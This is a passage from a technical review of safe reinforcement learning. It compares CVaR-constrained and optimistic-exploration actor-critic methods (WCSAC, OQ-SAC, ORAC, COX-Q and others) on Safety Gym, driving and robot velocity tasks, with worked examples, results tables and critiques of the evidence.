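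φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The factor in brackets is about 0.20 at ε = 0.9, 0.80 at ε = 0.5 and 1.75 at ε = 0.1. The actor maximises Q_r − λΓ plus the entropy bonus, and the multiplier λ rises when the average Γ over a batch exceeds the limit. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the discounted limit is 2.5, Γ is 2.2 at ε = 0.9, so λ falls, and 2.8 at ε = 0.5, so λ rises.

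The formula resembles the upper confidence bound in CAL, but the standard deviation in WCSAC measures variation in the cost itself, which remains even if the critic is perfect. CAL uses the standard deviation between critics, which shrinks as they learn.

Yang and colleagues tested the Gaussian version on a Point robot with a fixed goal, a fixed hazard and a cost limit of 15. They trained each algorithm three times and ran each final policy for 100 episodes.

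| Algorithm | Average cost | CVaR_0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring cost | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, ε = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag kept its average cost within the limit, but its worst episodes were more than twice as costly as those of the agent that ignored cost. About 99% of its total cost came from the worst 30 of its 300 episodes. Only WCSAC at ε = 0.1 brought CVaR_0.1 below 15, and it had the lowest return of the five agents. At ε = 0.9, WCSAC had a higher return and a lower cost than SAC-Lag. Some of this difference may be chance, because a limit at ε = 0.9 is close to an ordinary limit on the average and each agent had three training runs.

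The Gaussian assumption fails when large costs are rare. In the opening example, the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is about 87. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation has a CVaR_0.1 of 173 instead of the true 200, and a CVaR_0.05 of 200 instead of the true 400.

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a second version that uses an implicit quantile network (IQN), which takes a probability u as an extra input and outputs the corresponding quantile. Averaging its outputs for random values of u between 1 − ε and 1 gives the CVaR, which replaces Q_c as before.

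They compared the two versions on a toy problem in which spies gather information and leave traces, which count as costs. When every spy completed 100 missions, total costs were roughly Gaussian and both versions met the limit. When unproductive spies had to retire after five missions, the cost distribution had two peaks, and at ε = 0.1 only the quantile version met the limit.

They also tested both versions on two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 25, using ten training runs and a total of 1,000 test episodes per method. The table gives return, average cost and CVaR_0.5.

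| Method | PointGoal | CarButton |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, ignoring cost | 28.9 / 62.8 / 71.6 | 21.4 / 201.1 / 247.1 |
| Gaussian, ε = 1 (SAC-Lag) | 23.1 / 40.4 / 61.2 | 11.5 / 65.0 / 80.9 |
| Gaussian, ε = 0.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 / 38.3 | 7.1 / 58.5 / 63.0 |
| Quantile, ε = 1 | 15.5 / 23.4 / 28.7 | 1.4 / 24.0 / 32.3 |
| Quantile, ε = 0.5 | 9.2 / 20.8 / 22.6 | 0.6 / 16.0 / 20.1 |

Only the quantile versions met their limits. Lowering ε from 1 to 0.5 reduced their return by 40% on PointGoal, and on CarButton their return was almost zero at either level. Much of the improvement in safety came from the quantile critic rather than the tail limit, since at ε = 1 the quantile and Gaussian versions both limit only the average. With the Gaussian critic, the multiplier soon settled at a small value although the policy was unsafe, which suggests that the critic underestimated the cost.

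Costs vary surprisingly little across episodes in these results. For the quantile version at ε = 0.5 on PointGoal, the average cost works out to 22.6 in the worse half of episodes and 19.0 in the better half.

### Two different tails

A WCSAC critic learns the distribution of the discounted cost from a given state and action onwards, but a user cares about the undiscounted cost of a whole episode, in which late collisions count as much as early ones.

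Costs can also vary between starting layouts rather than within them. Suppose that, without discounting, one layout in ten always leads to a cost of 100 and the others to no cost. If the critic can distinguish the layouts, it correctly predicts a cost of 100 or 0 with certainty, so the CVaR in each layout equals the mean. These CVaRs average 10 over all layouts, which meets a limit of 25, but the CVaR_0.1 of episode costs across all layouts is 100. Yang and colleagues define safety as meeting the limit in every state the policy visits, which would rule out such a policy. But their multiplier depends on the average of Γ over stored states, so it does not enforce this definition.

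*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) avoids this problem in the multiplier by calculating CVaR from the measured costs of recent episodes. Suppose that, of the last ten episodes, five cost 0, three cost 10, one cost 40 and one cost 80. With a limit of 25, their average of 15 would lower the multiplier. The worst half averages 30, so the multiplier rises. The actor still relies on a quantile critic to judge which actions are risky.

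### Different optimisers for reward and cost

Safe Langevin SAC (SL-SAC) trains its reward and cost critics with different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a critic's parameters to reduce its error. For the reward critics, Keswani and colleagues use adaptive stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every update. They expect the noise to move the critics away from solutions that fit the stored data but generalise badly, and to keep the three pairs of critics from becoming too similar. When they replaced this optimiser with AdamW, a common one that doesn't add noise, returns were lower and costs varied more.

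The cost critic has to estimate the upper quantiles precisely, so it uses AdamW. With the noisy optimiser, it learned less steadily on three velocity tasks. On Walker2d, the agent did not stay consistently safe late in training, and on HalfCheetah the cost estimates oscillated more and converged more slowly.

Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root mean squared error of the quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√ε. This bound is 1.4δ at ε = 0.5 and 3.2δ at ε = 0.1, so a stricter risk level requires a more accurate critic. They could have lowered the limit by this amount as a safety margin but chose not to, partly because the critic's training loss became small. A small loss is only weak evidence of accuracy, because it is measured against targets built from the critic's own estimates, which may be too low.

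With ε = 0.5 and five training runs per task, SL-SAC kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on each of ten Safety Gymnasium tasks. It had the lowest cost of six off-policy methods on seven tasks, counting one tie. Among the methods that met the limit, it also had the highest return on Ant, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, but on none of the four navigation tasks. On PointCircle1, SL-SAC had a return of 46.7 and a cost of 19.2, while TD3-Lag had a return of 69.6 and a cost of 4.0. In a driving simulator with a much stricter limit of 0.1, every method exceeded the limit.

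These results give only average costs. They show that SL-SAC often satisfies an ordinary limit, but not that it controls the worst episodes.

### When the worst episodes can be brought within the limit

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured those episodes to find out which policies that look acceptable on average are unsafe in the tail, and when tail cost can be brought within the limit without reducing return. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and called it tail-safe if its ten costliest episodes had an average cost of at most 25.

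None of the five standard algorithms first tested on three navigation tasks was tail-safe. Their CVaR_0.1, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes, was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also broke the ordinary limit on average cost. On PointGoal1, for example, SAC-Lag had a return of 25.4, an average cost of 48 and a CVaR_0.1 of 116. The exception was CPO on PointGoal1, which had an average cost of 19, but its CVaR_0.1 was 139 and its return only 2.9.

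Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint:

- pursuing reward only in states from which a critic predicts that the agent can stay safe;
- adding the remaining cost budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues do;
- adjusting the multiplier according to the worst recent episodes;
- using a quantile cost critic with CVaR as the penalty.

The experiments consisted of 38 training runs, each with a single seed. On PointGoal1, stronger penalties drove the return towards zero, while CVaR_0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. The multiplier in the third approach was based on little information, because it used the worst 10% of the last ten episodes, which is a single episode.

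The controller OQ-SAC (optimistic quantile-CVaR SAC) adapts ORAC, an earlier risk-averse method. It has three reward critics and three cost critics, and each cost critic predicts 16 quantiles of the discounted cost. The actor's penalty uses the four highest quantiles, or the top quarter (ε = 0.25). A quarter of each training batch comes from the 10% of stored transitions with the highest cost, so the critics train on rare violations more often.

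While collecting data, OQ-SAC shifts each action slightly in the direction that looks best under optimistic estimates of reward and cost. The reward estimate is the mean plus two standard deviations, and the cost estimate is the mean minus one standard deviation. The actor's training objective does not include this shift.

Although the study focuses on constraints, OQ-SAC penalizes CVaR with a fixed weight, and its updates don't use the limit of 25. The weight is 20 to 30 for velocity tasks and 0.06 to 0.15 for navigation. Tetteh and Fleming chose a fixed weight after an adjustable multiplier was unstable in a single run on Ant, where the final policy's return was −628.

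The table gives return, average cost and CVaR_0.1 for the main comparison, in which most results come from three training runs.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, velocity | 2,868 / 0 / 0 | 3,255 / 308 / 597 |
| Hopper, velocity | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 70 / 97 |
| Ant, velocity | 2,656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 2.9 / 6.1 |
| Walker2d, velocity | 1,617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 1.6 / 6.8 |
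| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. It failed on every navigation task. On PointPush1, both algorithms kept the average cost within the limit, but their costs in the tail far exceeded it.

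Success on the velocity tasks did not depend on modelling the tail. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced CVaR with the average cost in the actor's penalty, the agent stayed tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper rose from 877 to 1,246. It also stayed tail-safe on both tasks when they removed the exploratory shift. Even SAC-Lag became tail-safe when they trained it with a stricter limit on the average cost, 10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper, though they tried this with only one seed.

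Tetteh and Fleming conclude that rare large costs could be controlled where a policy could reliably produce safe, high-return episodes. In the individual OQ-SAC policies they examined, all HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were safe, with median returns above 2,900. On PointButton1, only 7% were safe, and on PointGoal2 the safe episodes earned almost nothing. The costliest navigation episodes accumulated violations over long stretches rather than through brief accidental contacts.

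This describes the pattern more than it explains it. A policy can be tail-safe only if more than 90% of its episodes stay within the limit, so tail-safe policies have frequent safe episodes by definition. The pattern also coincides exactly with the division between velocity and navigation tasks. To vary the difficulty within one task, Tetteh and Fleming changed the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one seed. CVaR_0.1 was 41 with one hazard, 116 with two, 82 with four, 177 with eight and 397 with sixteen. The two-hazard result breaks the trend, and the return there was about zero. No setting was tail-safe, so the test does not show where control becomes possible.

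Weak training may account for some of the navigation failures. SAC-Lag had a return of −2.6 on PointButton1 after a million steps here, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it had a return of 32.6 at an average cost of 26.9. A robot that has not learned the task may also not have learned how to leave a hazard.

### What a tail limit still permits

If CVaR_0.1 is at most 25, fewer than 10% of episodes can have a cost above 25. Keswani and colleagues derive a tighter bound for costs whose tail falls off exponentially, which is 3.7% at this risk level (ε = 0.1). Their published formula has 1 − ε where it should have ε, because the proof measures the risk level from the opposite end of the distribution. The published and corrected formulas give the same bound at ε = 0.5, the level used in their experiments.

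The remaining episodes can be as bad as the environment allows. An agent that incurs a cost of 1 at all 1,000 steps of one episode in 400, and no cost otherwise, has a CVaR_0.1 of exactly 25. A test of 100 episodes would miss such an episode 78% of the time. If even one such episode is unacceptable, the designer needs a limit on the cost of every episode and many more test episodes than the usual 100.

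Nor does a tail limit make training safe. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that WCSAC cannot ensure safety while the agent is still learning.

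## Limiting the harm done while collecting data

A limit on average or tail cost applies to the policy the algorithm is training. An off-policy agent may explore with a riskier policy, whose cost does not appear in the Lagrangian.

Suppose a running robot has learned to move 0.1 metres per second below its speed limit, and exploration noise changes its speed at each step with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second. The robot then exceeds the limit on about 16% of steps, which gives a data-collection cost of about 159 per 1,000 steps. Without the noise, its test cost is zero. If the multiplier is adjusted using a cost critic for the noise-free policy, it stays low throughout.

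Li and colleagues require both policies to stay within the cost limit d. Changing only the training update, as Liu and colleagues do with guided actions, cannot ensure this.

### States from earlier policies

Stored states from risky early policies can make the current policy's cost estimate too high. The estimate can also be too low if early policies stayed far from any hazard, because their states have low predicted costs and pull the average down. Suppose 40% of the stored states have a predicted cost of 0, and the rest, which match the states the current policy visits, average 4. The overall average is 2.4, so the agent appears to meet a discounted cost limit of 2.5 while exceeding it by 60%.

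*Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2023) corrects part of this error by reweighting the stored data. A transition counts double if the new policy is twice as likely to choose its action as the policy that collected it. The weights correct for the difference in actions, but the states still come from the old policies. Kim and Oh prove that the remaining error is small if the new policy stays close to both the current policy and the policies that collected the data.

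Off-policy TRC therefore allows smaller updates when the current policy has moved away from the buffer. It measures both the size of an update and the distance from the buffer by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. In the experiments, an update could normally change the policy by up to 0.001. By the method's formula, this limit falls to 0.00038 if the current policy is 0.001 away from the buffer, and to 0.00008 if it is 0.01 away.

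When Kim and Oh instead treated the old data as if the current policy had collected them, the agent violated the constraint more often. On a navigation task with the Point robot, increasing the training batch from 2,000 to 10,000 steps also reduced total violations during training from 85,211 to 27,951. Doubling the buffer from 50,000 to 100,000 steps made hardly any difference. Off-policy TRC reuses old experience but collects new data with the current policy, so it doesn't need a separate exploration policy.

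### Optimistic exploration

Other off-policy methods explore with a separate policy because ordinary exploration is inefficient. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues, 2019) identifies two causes of this inefficiency in SAC and TD3. Both algorithms train the actor on a low estimate of reward, so the agent may settle on an action that only appears best and stop trying alternatives that would correct the error. Their random noise is also symmetric, so half of the agent's trials are in the direction the policy has just moved away from, where the agent already has data.

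Optimistic actor-critic, the algorithm they propose, explores using a high estimate instead. If two critics predict rewards of 10 and 12, their mean is 11 and their standard deviation is 1. With an optimism coefficient of 4, the estimate is 15. The algorithm then shifts the average action in the direction g in which this estimate rises fastest:

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) · Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here μ_T is the average action of the policy in training, Σ is the variance of its actions, and δ limits the KL divergence between the two policies. With a single action dimension, the action shifts by √(2δ) standard deviations, however steep the estimate is. A slope that is mostly noise therefore shifts the action as far as a reliable one does.

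The agent recalculates the shift at every step and uses it only to collect data. The actor and critics still train on cautious estimates, so the optimism does not cause the overestimation that TD3 was designed to avoid. Ciosek and colleagues expect the limit δ to make catastrophically bad actions less likely, but their method has no cost signal. The method favours actions the critics disagree about, and the agent may have rarely tried those actions because they are dangerous.

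### ORAC: optimism about cost as well

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add cost to this kind of exploration. Their algorithm, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), extends WCSAC. While collecting data, it shifts each action towards a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of the CVaR of cost. The weight on cost is:

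λ̄ = max(0, λ − (d − Q̂_c))

Q̂_c is the low estimate of the cost. With λ = 2 and a limit of 2.5, the weight falls to 1 if the estimate is 1.5 and rises to 3.5 if it is 4. The agent therefore pursues reward more strongly where it expects to stay within the limit.

McCarthy and colleagues developed ORAC because risk-averse agents can be too cautious to discover good solutions. In their test maze, a short path usually costs 2 but costs 20 if a guard is present, while a longer path always costs 4. They limited the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes to 5, which rules out the short path. They trained each algorithm ten times for 500,000 steps.

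| Probability of a guard | SAC-Lag: runs that found the long path | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 0% | 30% | 80% |

SAC-Lag took the short path, which meets a limit of 5 on average cost. The WCSAC runs that failed got stuck and took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues added a small bonus in one corner to encourage agents to explore the long path, so the maze somewhat favours both risk-averse methods.

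The gains were smaller on Safety Gymnasium. On PointButton1, the limit on tail cost, the average cost of the worse half of episodes, was 10. ORAC had a tail cost of 9.6 and a return of 13.9, while WCSAC had a tail cost of 11.9 and a return of 14.2. The tail costs had standard deviations of about 3 across runs. In a simulation of building energy use, ORAC improved the return from −1,418 to −1,299, and both methods met the limit.

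All these figures describe the finished policies. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration and aims only to produce a policy that is safe in use. If the cost critics predict 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the low estimate is 2, so an action that probably exceeds a limit of 2.5 appears to stay within it. The shift also starts large, at four standard deviations of the policy's own noise, and shrinks to zero during training.

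### COX-Q: choosing a direction

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q (constrained optimistic exploration Q-learning) to limit the data-collection cost directly. It extends SAC and keeps the optimistic shift, but changes the shift's direction and length. In each state, it calculates two gradients with respect to the action: g_r for the high reward estimate and g_c for the low cost estimate.

If the average cost estimate is within the limit, the agent explores in the direction g_r and ignores cost. The published pseudocode differs from the text by using g_r − λg_c in safe states too.

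In unsafe states, COX-Q starts from g_r − λg_c and checks whether this direction would raise the predicted cost or lower the predicted reward. If so, it removes the part that causes the conflict. Suppose a car can accelerate and steer, with equal variance in both actions. Accelerating raises reward by 3 and cost by 2 per unit, while steering left lowers cost by 1 and doesn't change reward. The table gives the direction as a pair of numbers, the first for acceleration and the second for steering left.

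| Multiplier λ | Original direction | Conflict | Direction used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | raises cost | (0.6, 1.2) |
| 1.3 | (0.4, 1.3) | none | (0.4, 1.3) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | lowers reward | (0, 2) |

At λ = 0.5, the car would mostly accelerate without the correction. With it, the car mostly steers, and its predicted cost stays the same to a first approximation. At λ = 2, the original direction combines steering with braking, but COX-Q removes the braking because it lowers reward. The exploratory shift therefore cannot slow the car down, even where braking would be safest. The actor can still learn to brake because the correction applies only to the shift.

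### COX-Q: limiting the length of the shift

COX-Q then uses the average of the cost critics to decide how far to shift the action. If the predicted cost does not rise in the chosen direction, the agent can use the full shift. If it does rise, the agent moves only until the prediction reaches the limit d. For example, if d is 2.5, the current prediction is 2.1 and the full shift would raise it by 0.8, the agent takes half the shift. If the prediction were already 2.6, the agent would not shift the action.

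This check covers one action at a time, so every action can pass it while the policy as a whole exceeds the limit. A cost critic predicts the discounted cost of taking an action once and following the actor from then on, but the exploring agent shifts its action at every step. If each shift adds 0.02 to that prediction and γ is 0.99, the exploring policy's discounted cost is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2 higher than the actor's.

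COX-Q therefore also uses the measured cost of recent transitions to adjust δ, which sets the maximum shift. It lowers δ while this cost is above the limit and raises it, up to a fixed maximum, while the cost is below. Li and colleagues instead justify the adjustment by noting that gradients near an optimum are close to zero and keep changing sign, so a shift of fixed length would only add noise.

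The adjustment uses measured costs, so it can respond to violations that the critics fail to predict. But it can remove only the cost that the shift adds. At δ = 0, the agent still explores with SAC's ordinary noise, and the actor may be unsafe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate critics leave the data-collection cost poorly controlled, especially early in training.

### Truncated quantile critics

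To make its critics more reliable, COX-Q uses five for reward and five for cost, each of which predicts a set of quantiles. To form the training target for each signal, it pools and sorts the quantiles from all five critics, then drops some of the highest values for reward and some of the lowest for cost. This counters the critics' usual tendency to overestimate reward and underestimate cost.

Suppose two cost critics predict quantiles of 0, 0, 2, 6 and 0, 1, 3, 8. The average of all eight is 2.5, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 3.33. The designer can set the degree of caution by choosing how many of the lowest values to drop.

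The method also uses differences between the critics to set the high and low estimates for exploration. Li and colleagues regard this as its main weakness. All the critics learn from the same pooled targets, so they may come to agree even about unfamiliar actions. The agent would then overestimate how well it knows those actions.

### Driving tests

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left at either an intersection without traffic lights or a T-junction. It earned reward for distance travelled and for reaching its goal, and received a cost of 10 for a collision, leaving the road or a serious traffic violation. Episodes timed out after 60 seconds.

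Each method was trained once, for 512,000 steps, and tested in 2,000 episodes. The table gives test collisions, test timeouts and the number of unsafe events during training. The ORAC version in this test used the same type of critics as COX-Q.

| Scenario | PPO with PID multiplier | SAC-Lag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 331 / 0 / 3,697 | 194 / 2 / 1,570 | 186 / 1 / 1,544 | 97 / 887 / 3,215 | 99 / 0 / 1,665 |
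| Intersection | 183 / 0 / 4,969 | 33 / 0 / 1,755 | 23 / 1 / 739 | 18 / 12 / 3,589 | 12 / 0 / 1,123 |
| T-junction | 195 / 0 / 5,513 | 55 / 0 / 1,965 | 36 / 17 / 1,675 | 28 / 86 / 3,837 | 21 / 5 / 1,794 |

The comparison between ORAC and COX-Q gives the clearest evidence for the new exploration rule. COX-Q had 48% to 69% fewer unsafe events than ORAC during training. In overtaking, the two had almost the same number of test collisions, but the ORAC car ran out of time in 44% of episodes. Among the episodes that did not time out, ORAC collided in 8.7% and COX-Q in 5.0%.

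CAL, which combines a cautious cost estimate with a quadratic penalty, did the least harm during training in all three scenarios. At the intersection, it had 384 fewer unsafe events than COX-Q during training, but ten more violations in total over the 2,000 test episodes. At these rates, COX-Q would need about 77,000 trips after training for its fewer violations to offset its extra unsafe events. A designer can ignore the unsafe events during training only if they happen in simulation.

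These differences are uncertain because each method was trained only once. The gap between 12 and 23 collisions at the intersection is just under two standard errors when counting only the variation between test episodes, and training with another random seed could also change it.

On-policy PPO had the most unsafe events, although it collects data with the policy it is trying to make safe. It was trained for few steps for an on-policy method, so the policy remained poor throughout. Reusing data can therefore reduce the total harm even if the exploration policy is somewhat riskier.

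None of the policies met the cost limit, which Li and colleagues set at 0.01 per episode, or two violations in 2,000 episodes. COX-Q had 14 violations at the intersection. The researchers deliberately set the limit low to keep the agent in unsafe states and test how COX-Q resolves conflicts between reward and cost. They switched off the adjustment of δ, which would have reduced the shift to zero, and kept all the low cost quantiles. The driving results therefore provide little evidence about those two parts of the method.

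The design of the cost signal also affected what the agent learned while exploring. When leaving the road had a lower cost than a collision, the car drove off the road instead of learning to avoid other vehicles. When episodes continued after a violation, the car often stayed off the road, and the buffer filled with useless experience. A cost based on time to collision sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

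### Speed limits and navigation

Li and colleagues tested the full method, COX-Q, on velocity tasks with four simulated robots, using ten random seeds for each. In the middle and late phases of training, its data-collection cost stayed close to or below the limit, and its test cost soon fell almost to zero. The other methods exceeded the limit during training on at least one robot. On Humanoid, none of the other methods learned to move fast enough to break the speed limit, so their low costs there are not evidence of safe exploration.

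Li and colleagues then separated the effects of the critics and the exploration rule. The quantile critics accounted for most of the gain in return. Optimistic exploration raised the safety cost during data collection in both ORAC and COX-Q, but COX-Q kept the increase within the limit. A designer who cares most about this cost could therefore use the quantile critics without optimistic exploration.

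The results were different for navigation. On five tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q's returns matched or exceeded those of the other off-policy methods, with the largest gains on CarButton1, CarButton2 and PointPush1. Its data-collection cost and test cost both eventually fell below the limit. But the agent performed about as well with ORAC's exploration rule or with no optimistic shift, so the choice of rule made little difference. In the first 200,000 steps, the reward and cost gradients conflicted in fewer than 10% of cases, and in fewer than 2% on PointPush1.

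Early in navigation training, costs were too rare for the critics to learn them quickly. The critics underestimated cost, and the agent exceeded the limit both while collecting data and in tests. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation, rather than exploration, is the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs. This is plausible because the step check relies on the same critics. Where they underestimate cost, COX-Q may treat an unsafe state as safe and explore for reward alone.

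They suggest training more often on informative transitions. This may not be enough, since Tetteh and Fleming's OQ-SAC already favoured transitions that incurred safety costs and still failed at navigation.

### Tracking the remaining budget

COX-Q compares the predicted future cost with the full limit at every step, however much cost the agent has already incurred. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracks the remaining budget, as Sootla and colleagues do, but uses it to choose between two policies' actions.

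Residual-budget guide arbitration, a method intended for robotic hands, starts with a guide policy trained on existing data. A second policy learns online. During the early part of an episode, each policy proposes an action, and a cost critic estimates the future cost of both. The agent takes the guide's action if its estimated cost fits the remaining budget and exceeds that of the online policy's action by no more than a set margin. Otherwise, the agent takes the online policy's action if its estimated cost fits the budget. If neither action fits, the agent takes the one with the lower estimated cost.

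Suppose the cost limit is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 7, and the margin is 1. Ignoring discounting, the remaining budget is 3. If the estimated cost is 2.5 for the guide's action and 2.0 for the online policy's action, the guide acts. If the estimate for the guide's action is 3.5 instead, the online policy acts.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues prove that if an action fits the budget, the cost so far plus the expected future cost exceeds the limit by at most the critic's largest error. The expected future cost assumes that the current online policy chooses every action after that one. The guarantee does not apply if neither action fits the budget.

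The guide's part of each episode shrinks during training and eventually disappears. After that, the online policy acts without any budget check, so safety depends on what the policy has learned. The critic learns only from online experience, so it is likely to be least accurate at the start of training, when the choice between the two actions matters most.

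## How much return safety costs in experiments

A safer policy usually has a lower return, and the size of the drop depends on the task and the cost limit. Researchers measure it by training policies at many penalty weights and plotting each policy's return against its cost. The upper edge of these points approximates the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which return cannot increase without cost increasing too.

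### Reading the slope

The slope of the frontier is the return gained per extra unit of cost allowed. In the corridor, mixtures of the short and long routes lie on a straight line with slope 3.69, which is also the penalty weight at which the agent switches routes. An agent with a fixed penalty weight avoids a unit of cost only if doing so loses less return than the weight. On a smooth frontier, it therefore settles where the slope equals the weight.

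The steeper the slope of return against the cost limit, the more return a slightly stricter limit loses. Like a penalty weight, the slope depends on the reward scale, so it is more useful for comparing cost limits within a task than for comparing tasks.

A sweep can also leave gaps. In the corridor, it would find only the two end points, so a smooth curve through them would show intermediate policies that no training run produced.

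### Frontiers for eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues drew such frontiers for PPO from their sweep of 25 fixed weights on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks. The tasks were Circle, Goal, Button and Push for the Point robot, and the velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and the plots show average return and cost over the last 5% of those steps.

The frontiers had three distinct shapes:

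- On PointCircle1, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it.
- On PointButton1, the slope is roughly the same everywhere, so each unit of safety costs about the same return.
- On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

The Hopper curve cannot be the true frontier if the agent may randomise. Mixing two policies can reach any point on the straight line between them, so the best achievable curve never gets steeper as the permitted cost rises. Where the measured curve gets steeper, a mixture of a cautious and a fast policy would earn more return than the policies in between at the same cost. Imperfect training or smoothing probably explains the bend, since results varied widely between seeds.

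Individual results on PointCircle1 suggest that most of the drop in return occurs at costs of only a few units, a narrower range than the description implies. One set of runs had a return of 43.4 at a cost of 3.9, and another had a return of 46.1 at a cost of 23.4.

Spoor and colleagues found steeper slopes in the velocity tasks than in the navigation tasks, and concluded that the limits in the velocity tasks are more restrictive. They also noted that the two groups of tasks have different scales of return and cost, which could alone produce the difference in slopes.

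They rescaled the gradients so that reward and cost influence the policy update equally at a penalty weight of 1, whatever their units. The weights therefore also don't measure how much reward is traded for each unit of cost. The weight they chose for a cost limit of 25 still ranged from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1.

### Fixed weights and adjusted multipliers at the same limit

In the study's other 480 runs, Spoor and colleagues compared three ways of meeting a given limit: the fixed weight taken from the sweep, the ordinary gradient rule for the multiplier, and a PID-controlled multiplier. The results on PointGoal1 were as follows.

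| Cost limit | Fixed weight: return / cost | Gradient rule: return / cost | PID control: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |

At the stricter limit, PID control appears to earn more than three times the return of the other two methods, but its cost is almost three times what the limit allows. Its policy there resembles the ones the other methods learned at a limit of 25. All three methods exceeded the limit of 25, PID control by 23% and the other two by only about 2%. A table that marks results only as safe or unsafe does not show this difference.

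With the gradient rule, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced return by 16.2 and cost by 16.5, a slope of about 1. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the software library of that name, reports a return of 25.4 at a cost of 55.7 for PPO without a limit, which implies a much flatter slope of about 0.09 above a cost of 25. The same calculation for PointButton1 gives 0.27 below a cost of 25 and 0.17 above it, consistent with that task's nearly constant slope. These estimates are rough because the agents without a limit trained for only 10 million steps.

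The next table shows which method had the highest return among those that met each limit. The lower and higher limits were 10 and 25 for navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 for velocity tasks.

| Task | Lower limit: method, return / cost | Higher limit: method, return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | Fixed, 43.4 / 3.9 | PID, 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | Gradient, 6.6 / 9.1 | None met the limit |
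| PointButton1 | Gradient, 0.5 / 7.8 | PID, 5.4 / 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | Gradient, 0.6 / 8.9 | PID, 5.5 / 20.4 |
| Hopper, velocity | Gradient, 1,683 / 24.5 | PID, 1,713 / 347 |
| Walker2d, velocity | Gradient, 3,128 / 22.6 | Gradient, 3,400 / 382 |
| HalfCheetah, velocity | PID, 2,965 / 16.8 | Fixed, 4,089 / 284 |
| Ant, velocity | PID, 3,332 / 18.6 | Gradient, 2,727 / 323 |

Of the seven tasks that had a winner at both limits, six had a different winner at each. A method chosen by testing at a single limit could therefore be the wrong choice for another limit on the same task. Spoor and colleagues suggest testing each task at one limit on a steep part of its frontier and another on a flatter part, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1 or 5 and 400 for Walker2d.

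Some of these changes may be noise. On Ant, the gradient rule achieved a return of 3,387 with a limit of 25 and 2,727 with a limit of 400. A higher limit cannot lower the best possible return, so some runs at 400 must have trained badly.

The comparison may also understate how well PID control can perform. Spoor and colleagues tested one setting, with no derivative term and an integral coefficient of 0.0001. At the excess cost of 17.5 on PointGoal1, the published formula raises the multiplier by about 0.0017 per update. If the multiplier changes once per 20,000-step batch, a run has 1,750 updates, and raising the multiplier by 1 takes about 570 of them. The gradient rule had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the integral coefficient. PID control may therefore have exceeded the limit because its multiplier rose too slowly. According to OmniSafe's documentation, a high starting value or learning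 rate for the multiplier can lead to low return, while a low one can lead to violations.

### Do off-policy agents have different frontiers?

In a supplement, Spoor and colleagues repeated the sweep with SAC on PointCircle1, using 15 weights and five seeds. The SAC frontier had a different shape from PPO's, and PPO achieved more return at the same cost. They call these results preliminary.

The SAC settings may have contributed to the difference, because they give up much of the benefit of reusing data. The agent made one update for every 20 environment steps, with 256 transitions per update, so it used each stored transition about 13 times on average, compared with about 100 times in the original TD3 experiments. The actor's learning rate was also 60 times lower than PPO's.

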